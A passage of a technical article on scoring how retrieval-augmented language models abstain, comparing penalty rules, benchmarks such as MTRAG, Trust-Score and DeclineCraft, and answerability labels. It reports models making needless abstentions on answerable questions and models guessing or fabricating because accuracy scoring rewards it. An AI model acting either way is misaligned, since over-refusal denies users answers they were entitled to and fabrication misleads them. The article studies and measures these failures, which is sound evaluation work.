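*CalibraRL* (2026), a method for training RAG systems, estimates whether an abstention was necessary. It takes several replies to the same question, excludes those that say "I don't know", and calculates what share of the rest are correct. A high share suggests that abstaining was unnecessary, and the reward for abstaining takes this into account. But the method needs a known answer to each question, and it measures whether the model could have answered, not whether the retrieved text contained the answer.

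The verdict also depends on which text the information is missing from. In the tests for *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, CustomGPT.ai's system abstained 334 times. The collection lacked the answer in 45 of those cases, so only 13% of the abstentions were correct by that standard. But in 258 of the other 289, the system returned no citations, which the researchers took to mean that retrieval had found nothing. If they were right, at least 303 of the 334 abstentions (91%) were correct given the passages retrieved. (The second figure is less certain, because a product might leave out citations whenever it declines.)

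*Trust or Abstain?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates separately whether the context and the model's memory would each produce a right answer. In its cautious mode, the system abstains only when neither seems reliable. This rule makes sense for general knowledge, but someone asking about a contract may not want an answer from memory.

### When does answering pay?

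Another approach is to give abstentions zero and take points off for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and an abstention scores 0. If a system has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−k) = p − k(1 − p)

Abstaining is certain to score 0, so answering pays only if

p − k(1 − p) ≥ 0

p(1 + k) ≥ k

p ≥ k/(k + 1)

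With k = 4, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. A system that is 90% likely to be right can expect 0.9 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.5 points from answering. At 70% it can expect to lose half a point, so it should abstain. With k = 0 the threshold is also 0, and a guess never scores lower than an abstention.

In the 100-question example, A gets 70 − 30k points and B gets 60. B leads when k exceeds 1/3, and at k = 4, A's score falls to −50. But the equally weighted average of faithfulness and answer relevance put A ahead.

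Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces the rule to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale, with 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, where τ is the confidence threshold. With τ = 0.8, the scores are 0.2, −0.8 and 0, which are the k = 4 scores divided by five.

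### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) used the case k = 0 to explain why models keep making things up. They compared a model to a student taking an exam that gives 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Only a guess can earn the point, so leaving a blank is never the best choice, however unsure the student is.

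Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could score it below a reply containing a hallucination. Developers who train and select models by such scores therefore have a reason to prefer models that guess. Kalai and colleagues note that this also applies to RAG, since accuracy scoring still rewards a guess when the search doesn't produce a confident answer.

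OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns apply the penalty rule to its figures:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −0.51 | −2.76 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −0.04 | −0.82 |

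The older o4-mini scores higher on accuracy despite making almost three times as many errors. When errors are penalized, it scores clearly lower, although both models would have scored better by never answering.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which four leading models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. With one point deducted for each error, however, the same change raised the model's score from 0.43 to 0.52.

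The paper also argues that separate hallucination tests can't solve the problem, because lower scores on the many accuracy benchmarks may outweigh their results. Langfuse's separate refusal count has a similar weakness. The arithmetic is sound, but it is harder to establish how much of models' tendency to make things up comes from benchmark scoring. The experiment shows which version of a system each score favours, but it doesn't show which versions developers have chosen because of such scores.

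### Three commercial systems with a penalty of four

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* applied the rule with k = 4 to the three commercial RAG systems described earlier. One model sorted the replies into attempts and abstentions. Three judges from different model families then compared each attempt with the known answer, without being told which product had written it. All three agreed in 98.9% of cases.

For 18 questions, the documents lacked the answer. The researchers called these questions "canaries" and took off four points for any attempt to answer them, even a correct one.

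| System | Accuracy | Accuracy when it answered | Canary trials answered | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 98.0% | 12 of 54 | 0.925 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 97.0% | 53 of 54 | 0.916 | 0.793 | 0.588 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 97.5% | 9 of 54 | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.645 |

The products were almost equally accurate when they answered, and differed mainly in when they declined. Gemini's system had the highest accuracy, but OpenAI's scored highest at every penalty the researchers tried. Retrieval mattered far more than the choice of product, since GPT-5.4 without documents scored −1.933 at a penalty of k = 4.

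The differences between the products are less certain. At k = 4, OpenAI's lead over Gemini narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for multiple comparisons, and the gap between Gemini and CustomGPT.ai could easily have arisen by chance.

Much of Gemini's loss also came from the rule for canaries. Each of its 33 correct canary answers lost four points instead of earning one. If every product's correct canary answers had counted as correct, Gemini would have scored about 0.848 and OpenAI 0.872, and the gap would have shrunk from 0.069 to 0.024.

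The researchers penalized these answers because a system that relies on memory for public facts might invent answers about private documents. That is plausible, but they acknowledge they didn't test private documents. It is also not certain that all 33 answers came from memory. The paper describes the answers as absent from the whole collection because the document collected for each question lacked the answer, but one of the other 999 documents might have mentioned it.

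### Who should set the penalty?

The penalty k is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one, both measured against giving no answer. If a right answer saves a clerk 10 minutes of searching and a wrong one takes 40 minutes to find and correct, k is 4. A wrong filing deadline could justify a much higher penalty.

Kalai and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the ideal penalty might reflect real harm, but that this is impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They proposed stating a confidence threshold in each question, even an arbitrary one, so that the same known rule applies to every model. They conceded in a 2026 paper that real users rarely state a threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a related problem in training, where a fixed penalty builds in one attitude to risk that the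 model can't adapt to different users' needs.

A firm testing its own RAG system can choose k more easily than someone designing a general benchmark, because it knows what the system is for. The people who would be harmed by the system's mistakes should help choose k before anyone sees the results. A vendor has an interest in the choice. In the commercial comparison, CustomGPT.ai's system overtakes Gemini's at a k of about 5.6, which corresponds to a threshold of 85%. The researchers, who work for CustomGPT.ai, could have reported only a higher penalty, but they used k = 4 as their main setting, at which their own product came last of the three, and published the results for other penalties too.

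They didn't tell the products about the penalty, so the test measured their normal behavior. Telling a model the penalty might not change its behavior much. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) stated penalties from 0.1 to 100 points in their prompts and found that models hardly changed how often they abstained. The four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 experiment abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the consistency check they all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

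Even frequent abstention doesn't show that a model takes the risk of a wrong answer into account. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models with a stated threshold of 75%. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points.

A developer can instead ask the model how confident it is and apply the threshold in a separate program. Wang and colleagues calculated that this would have raised GPT-5-mini's score on a set of very hard exam questions with penalties of 10 or more. The score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, would have gone from −0.537 to −0.087, a large improvement but still worse than never answering. A threshold helps only as far as the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. All these experiments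 tested models without retrieved documents, so a RAG system might respond differently.

### Correct and needless abstentions still get the same zero

The expected-value rule gives an abstention the same score whether or not the answer was missing. In the commercial comparison, CustomGPT.ai's 45 abstentions on canaries and its 289 other abstentions all scored 0.

A needless abstention still lowers the score indirectly, because the system misses the point it could have earned. If CustomGPT.ai's system had answered those 289 correctly, its score would have risen from 0.767 to about 0.86, level with OpenAI's. But the score alone doesn't show whether an abstention was needless. Suppose a system answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the other 40. It scores 0.60 for any value of k. No system could have done better from the same context if it lacked all 40 answers, but if the context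 contained them, the system failed on 40% of the questions.

Following the threshold doesn't prevent needless abstentions either. At k = 4, a system that is 75% sure of its answer should abstain. If the answer was in the context, that abstention was needless by definition, even though it was right under the scoring rule.

If the questions are labeled as answerable or unanswerable, a scorer can give 1 point for a correct abstention and 0 for a needless one. A system that answers 60 questions correctly and declines the other 40 would then score 1.00 if those 40 were unanswerable and 0.60 if they were answerable.

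This would also make abstaining slightly more attractive. Suppose a system always answers correctly when the context contains the answer, and any answer it gives when the context doesn't contain one counts as wrong. Then p is also the probability that the answer is there, and abstaining earns 1 − p on average. Answering pays only if

p − k(1 − p) ≥ 1 − p

p ≥ (k + 1)/(k + 2)

With k = 4, the threshold rises from 0.80 to about 0.83.

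## Scoring methods that record whether the question could be answered

A scoring method can score correct and needless abstentions differently only if it records whether the system abstained and whether the question was answerable. Several benchmarks published since late 2024 record both. Some use them to correct an existing score, while others report separate rates for answerable and unanswerable questions.

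### MTRAG: overriding the score when a system abstains

*MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from 110 conversations between hired annotators and a live RAG system. The documents were Wikipedia pages, personal finance posts, government web pages and technical manuals. In each of the 842 tasks, a system replies to one question, given the conversation so far. The annotators marked each question as fully, partly or not at all answerable from the documents.

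The researchers used three ordinary scores, one of which was Ragas faithfulness. Before applying them, a separate judge decides whether the reply is an "I don't know". This judge is over 97% accurate. The final score then follows four rules, where φ stands for the ordinary score:

| | System answered fully or partly | System abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Question fully or partly answerable | φ | 0 |
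| Question unanswerable | 0 | 1 |

Katsis and colleagues added this step because the ordinary scores were not designed for replies in which a system says it doesn't know. The wording of such a reply may not match anything in the context.

In the five-reply example, (a) gets 1, while (b) and (d) get 0. Reply (c), which gives the wrong revenue figure, keeps its φ score because the question was answerable and the system answered it. That score is 0 if φ is faithfulness but 1 if φ is answer relevance, so the table doesn't correct other weaknesses in φ. Reply (e) should get 1, but a judge that mistook the revenue figure for a partial answer would give it 0.

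The rule also doesn't help much with partly answerable questions. A reply that admits one part is missing and a reply that invents that part both count as answers, so both keep their ordinary score. If that score is Ragas faithfulness, the two replies could score the same, as in the earlier calculation.

Katsis and colleagues also report how often each model's decision to answer or abstain matched the label. When models received the right passages, seven of the nine scored between 0.86 and 0.89. The paper's counts imply that only about 55 questions were unanswerable, and all of them should be among the 426 tasks in this comparison, so a system that never abstained would score about as well (371/426, or 0.87). The models struggled to abstain, even though they received no passages for the unanswerable questions.

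### Trust-Score: refusals, correctness and citations

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, proposed a score that gives abstention a third of the weight. They presented it at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference:

Trust-Score = (grounded refusals + answer correctness + citation quality) / 3

A question counts as answerable if the retrieved documents support at least one claim in the known answer, so the label depends on what the retriever found. With five documents retrieved per question, 338 of the 948 questions in one test set were unanswerable, and 793 of the 1,000 in another.

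The first part averages two F1 scores, one for refusing and one for answering. In the 100-question comparison, System B refuses 40 times, and 30 of those refusals are correct. Its precision for refusing is 0.75 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.86. B also answers 60 of the 70 answerable questions and none of the 30 unanswerable ones, which gives an F1 of 0.92 for answering. The average is 0.89.

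System A never refuses, so its F1 scores are 0 and 0.82, and their average is 0.41. A system that refused everything would also get 0 for one of the two scores, so its average could not exceed 0.5.

Answer correctness counts only claims that appear in both the known answer and the documents. Without this restriction, a model could score well by recalling the answer from training, which Song and colleagues consider a failure in RAG. The score combines the fraction of answered questions that were answered correctly with the fraction of answerable questions that were answered correctly. A's fractions are 70/100 and 70/70, which combine to 0.82, and B's are 60/60 and 60/70, which combine to 0.92. A's fabrications therefore lower both its correctness score and its refusal score.

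Citation quality measures whether the cited documents support each sentence and whether any of the citations are redundant.

The definitions are less suited to mixed cases. If the documents support one of five expected claims, the question counts as answerable, and a system that declines to answer gets no credit, even though most of the answer is missing. A refusal also cannot contain any claims. Reply (e) contains the revenue figure, so under a literal reading it would be an answer to an unanswerable question, which Song and colleagues class as a hallucination.

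They also trained models to score better, using 19,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. *DeclineCraft* later tested two of these models on its own questions. Training raised the smaller model's rate of correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3% and the larger one's from 57.0% to 89.7%. But the trained models attempted only 43.6% and 42.7% of the answerable questions, and their accuracy fell by more than half.

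The comparison is a little unfair, because the models were trained to abstain unless the documents state the answer, while *DeclineCraft* also accepts answers from memory. But this difference can't explain most of the abstentions. The smaller model abstained on 395 of the 700 answerable questions, and the retriever had missed the relevant passage for only about 63, so at least 330 of its abstentions were needless.

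### Reporting two rates

*DeclineCraft* tests models with questions about the video game *Minecraft*. Its 300 unanswerable questions are about features documented only after 31 March 2025, the cut-off date for the retrieval collection, and its 700 answerable questions come from older pages. The correct abstention rate is the share of the 300 to which a model responds that it doesn't have the answer. The attempt rate is the share of the 700 that it tries to answer. In the 100-question comparison, A would have a correct abstention rate of 0% and an attempt rate of 100%, and B would have 100% and 86%.

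The benchmark also combines the two rates into a "balanced F1", which treats answerable and unanswerable questions as equally common:

P = attempt rate / (attempt rate + 1 − correct abstention rate)

balanced F1 = 2 × P × attempt rate / (P + attempt rate)

These are four of its results with a single round of retrieval:

| Model | Attempt rate | Correct abstention rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
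| Gemma 4 31B | 95.7% | 83.3% | 90.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.7% | 87.7% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.6% | 33.0% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 99.4% | 13.0% | 69.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained correctly more often than any other general-purpose model in the study, but it also left a fifth of the answerable questions unanswered. Low combined scores can be misleading, because a system that answers everything still has a P of 0.5 and a balanced F1 of 66.7%. Qwen3-Next's 69.4% is barely higher than the score a system would get by never abstaining.

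Another limitation of the attempt rate is that it counts wrong answers, so reply (c) would count as a successful attempt to answer the revenue question. *DeclineCraft* therefore reports accuracy as a third figure.

### Does denying the premise count as abstaining?

One of the unanswerable questions is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is four, but the game's wiki documented the item only after the cut-off. One model replied that copper horse armour was not a recognized item and would therefore provide 0 points. This reply is neither an invented value for an item treated as real nor a statement that the model lacks the information.

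*DeclineCraft* labels such replies as premise denials and doesn't count them as correct abstentions. It also reports results under a lenient rule that does count them:

| | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Command A | 69.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.5 models | 35.1% | 73.9% |
| All configurations, average | 56.4% | 70.2% |

Command A is far ahead under the strict rule and slightly behind under the lenient one. Without retrieval, turning on "thinking", or reasoning before replying, lowered the average correct abstention rate by 14 percentage points under the strict rule but raised it by 1.9 points under the lenient one. Newer models did better than older ones only under the lenient rule.

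The strict rule seems right for most RAG systems, because a document collection rarely lists everything that exists. Neither "The firm does no research" nor "The report does not state research spending" contains an invented figure, but someone who believes the first will stop looking. The lenient rule makes more sense when the documents can show that the question's premise is false.

People find the distinction fairly hard to apply. When three annotators labelled 70 replies as abstentions, premise denials or answers, the average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.57. It rose to 0.67 when abstentions and denials counted as one category. The judge still matched the majority label on 96% of the replies. Most of the disagreements involved replies that said the context lacked the answer and then denied that the item existed.

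### The same question with and without its answer

If the answerable and unanswerable questions differ in subject or wording, a model might respond to that difference instead of to the missing information. Two studies avoid this by asking the same question with different contexts.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, paired contexts that contained the answer with copies in which they changed only the key information. For each of 39 models, they report how often it answered without sufficient information, how often it abstained when the information was there, and the share of pairs on which it made the right decision both times. A system that always answers or always abstains gets 0 on this last measure.

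| Model | Answered without the information | Abstained despite having it | Right decision both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0% | 7.5% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, thinking | 56.6% | 2.1% | 41.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.2% | 48.4% | 41.7% |

The last two models, Qwen and Olmo, have the same combined score but opposite faults. Only the separate rates show that Qwen should be more cautious and Olmo less so. A model can also be right to answer a question but still get the answer wrong. When Zhang and colleagues also required the answer to be correct, Gemma's score fell to 57.6%.

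*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) uses a similar pair of rates to compare ways of making three small models more cautious. The first is how often a model answers when it should abstain. The second is how often it abstains needlessly, counting only questions it can answer correctly when all the passages are relevant, so that a model is not penalized for declining questions that are too hard for it.

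When the answer was missing, models told to abstain if the context was insufficient answered 1% of the questions or fewer. Setiawan then edited a relevant passage to give a wrong answer, such as a different singer for a song. The needless abstentions in the table come from a separate condition, in which two of the five passages were irrelevant.

| Method | Answered from the misleading passage or otherwise | Abstained needlessly |
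|---|---|---|
| No instruction about abstaining | 58.2% | 2.2% |
| Instruction to abstain if the context is insufficient | 41.6% | 8.7% |
| Instruction to reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 11.5% |
| Abstain if the answer conflicts with the model's memory | 13.3% | 55.7% |

The last method has the best result in the first column, but it discarded more than half of the answers the models could have given.

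It is debatable whether a model should abstain when its only relevant passage is wrong. A reply that repeats the planted answer is faithful to its context, and that context would probably count as sufficient under Joren and colleagues' standard. A model can detect the error only if it conflicts with something else, such as a fact learned in training. Setiawan's first column therefore measures a kind of fact-checking. That could be valuable for public facts, but a model has no memory of a private contract to check the passage against. It seems better to keep this rate separate from the rate for missing information, as the study does.

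### A verdict for each part of the question

All these methods give one label to the whole question, which is awkward when the documents answer only part of it. Mohammadi's judge instead gives each part one of six verdicts:

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The material covers the part, and the reply answers from the material alone. | "Revenue was 40 million euros", if the user asked for it |
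| Answer plus claim | The reply answers a covered part but adds an unsupported claim about it. | "Revenue was 40 million euros, a record" |
| Correct withhold | The material doesn't cover the part, and the reply makes no claim about it. | (a) |
| Unsupported claim | The material doesn't cover the part, but the reply makes a claim about it. | (b) |
| Unnecessary withhold | The material covers the part, but the reply doesn't answer it. | (d) |
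| Refusal | The reply declines on safety or policy grounds. | "I can't discuss company finances" |

Refusals have their own verdict because a model that refused more often would otherwise look more careful about its sources.

Reply (e) states that the report doesn't give research spending, then adds the revenue. Question 1 has only one part, research spending, so the verdict is "correct withhold". The revenue figure doesn't affect the verdict, because it doesn't answer any part of the question and the page supports it. If the user had asked for both figures, (e) would get "correct withhold" for research and "correct answer" for revenue. Ragas, by contrast, might give the same reply 0.5 for faithfulness.

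*DeclineCraft* would probably also treat (e) as an abstention, because its judge allows a reply to give background facts after saying that the answer is missing, as long as the reply doesn't present them as the answer.

None of the six verdicts fits reply (c), which answers a covered part with a figure that contradicts the page. "Answer plus claim" comes closest, but it applies to an answer that is otherwise correct.

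The judge also counts an answer as withheld if the reply leaves it out without saying so. If the user asked for both figures and the reply gave only the revenue, the reply would get the same two verdicts as (e). That is reasonable for measuring whether a model makes things up, but a user might not notice that half of the question went unanswered. A developer who wants the system to point out gaps would need another verdict for omissions.

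### The 100-question comparison again

The table rescores System A, which made up 30 answers, and System B, which made up none but needlessly declined 10 questions. It assumes that the judges make no mistakes and that φ is 1 for a correct answer:

| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| MTRAG's rule | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Trust-Score, without citations | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Balanced F1 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
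| Penalty of 4 per wrong answer | −0.50 | 0.60 |

Only plain accuracy puts A ahead of B. MTRAG's rule leaves A's score at 0.70 and adds 0.30 to B's score for its correct abstentions. The penalty leaves B's score at 0.60 and subtracts 1.20 from A's score for its fabrications. Because one method rewards correct abstentions and the other penalizes fabrications, they can rank other systems differently.

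Suppose System C answers all 70 answerable questions correctly, abstains on 20 of the 30 unanswerable ones and makes up answers to the other 10. Under MTRAG's rule, C ties with B at 0.90, because a fabrication and a needless abstention both score 0. With a penalty of 4, C gets 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30, half of B's score. The two rates show the difference without a choice of penalty. C attempts every answerable question and abstains on 67% of the unanswerable ones, while B attempts 86% of the answerable questions and abstains on all the unanswerable ones.

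For most developers, the two rates and accuracy on answerable questions are probably the most useful results to report. Anyone who has to choose one system can then apply a penalty that suits the task.

### Who decides what was answerable?

Labeling questions as answerable or unanswerable takes work. For *DeclineCraft*, one model wrote the questions and another checked them against the older pages. The researchers then reviewed every unanswerable question by hand and replaced 21 malformed ones. Katsis and colleagues had little success generating unanswerable questions automatically, because the documents often contained at least part of the answer. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) presents a way to automatically generate six categories of unanswerable requests for a developer's own document collection, though the developer should still check a sample.

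A judge can also decide from the context whether the question could be answered. TruLens has an "Answerability" template that classifies whether a source can answer the question, and an "Abstention" template that detects replies such as "I don't know". The ordinary groundedness score uses neither template, so a developer has to select the version whose name ends in "consider_answerability".

The template reference doesn't explain how the special version turns the two verdicts into a score. The natural rule would be to give an abstention 1 if the source can't answer the question, as in (a), and 0 if it can, as in (d). This would work on live traffic without labels, but the judge could be wrong about whether the source can answer the question, as well as about the reply.

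A method also needs to detect abstentions reliably. If MTRAG's detector misclassified 3% of every kind of reply, A's score in the comparison would fall from 0.70 to about 0.69 and B's from 0.90 to about 0.87. B would still rank higher, but the detector's error rate on abstentions could be higher than its overall rate.

The score also depends on whether questions are labelled answerable based on the whole collection or only on the retrieved passages. Suppose the collection answers 70 of 100 questions, but the retriever finds only 50 of those answers. A system answers those 50 questions correctly and abstains on the rest. Under MTRAG's rule, it scores 0.80 if the labels are based on the collection, because 20 of its abstentions count as needless, and 1.00 if they are based on the retrieved passages.

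This difference matters in MTRAG itself, which labels questions as answerable or not based on the whole collection. Its best retriever found, on average, only 52% of the relevant passages in its top five results. If the retriever missed the answer and the model correctly reported that, the model would get 0.

Labels based on retrieved passages go out of date whenever the retriever changes. Song and colleagues' definition makes them relatively easy to update, because a program can check the new documents against the claims in the known answers. Labels based on the collection last longer but still need updating when someone adds a document.

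If a method lets models answer from memory, a new model that has learned the answers can also make the labels out of date. *DeclineCraft* checks for this by asking the unanswerable questions without retrieval. GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, at 19.8%, although its published knowledge cut-off predates every page containing the answers. The researchers concluded that its correct answers were guesses based on how similar items work. Since no other model did better, they found no evidence that any model had learned the new pages. When a future model does, they can build a new set of questions with a later cut-off date.
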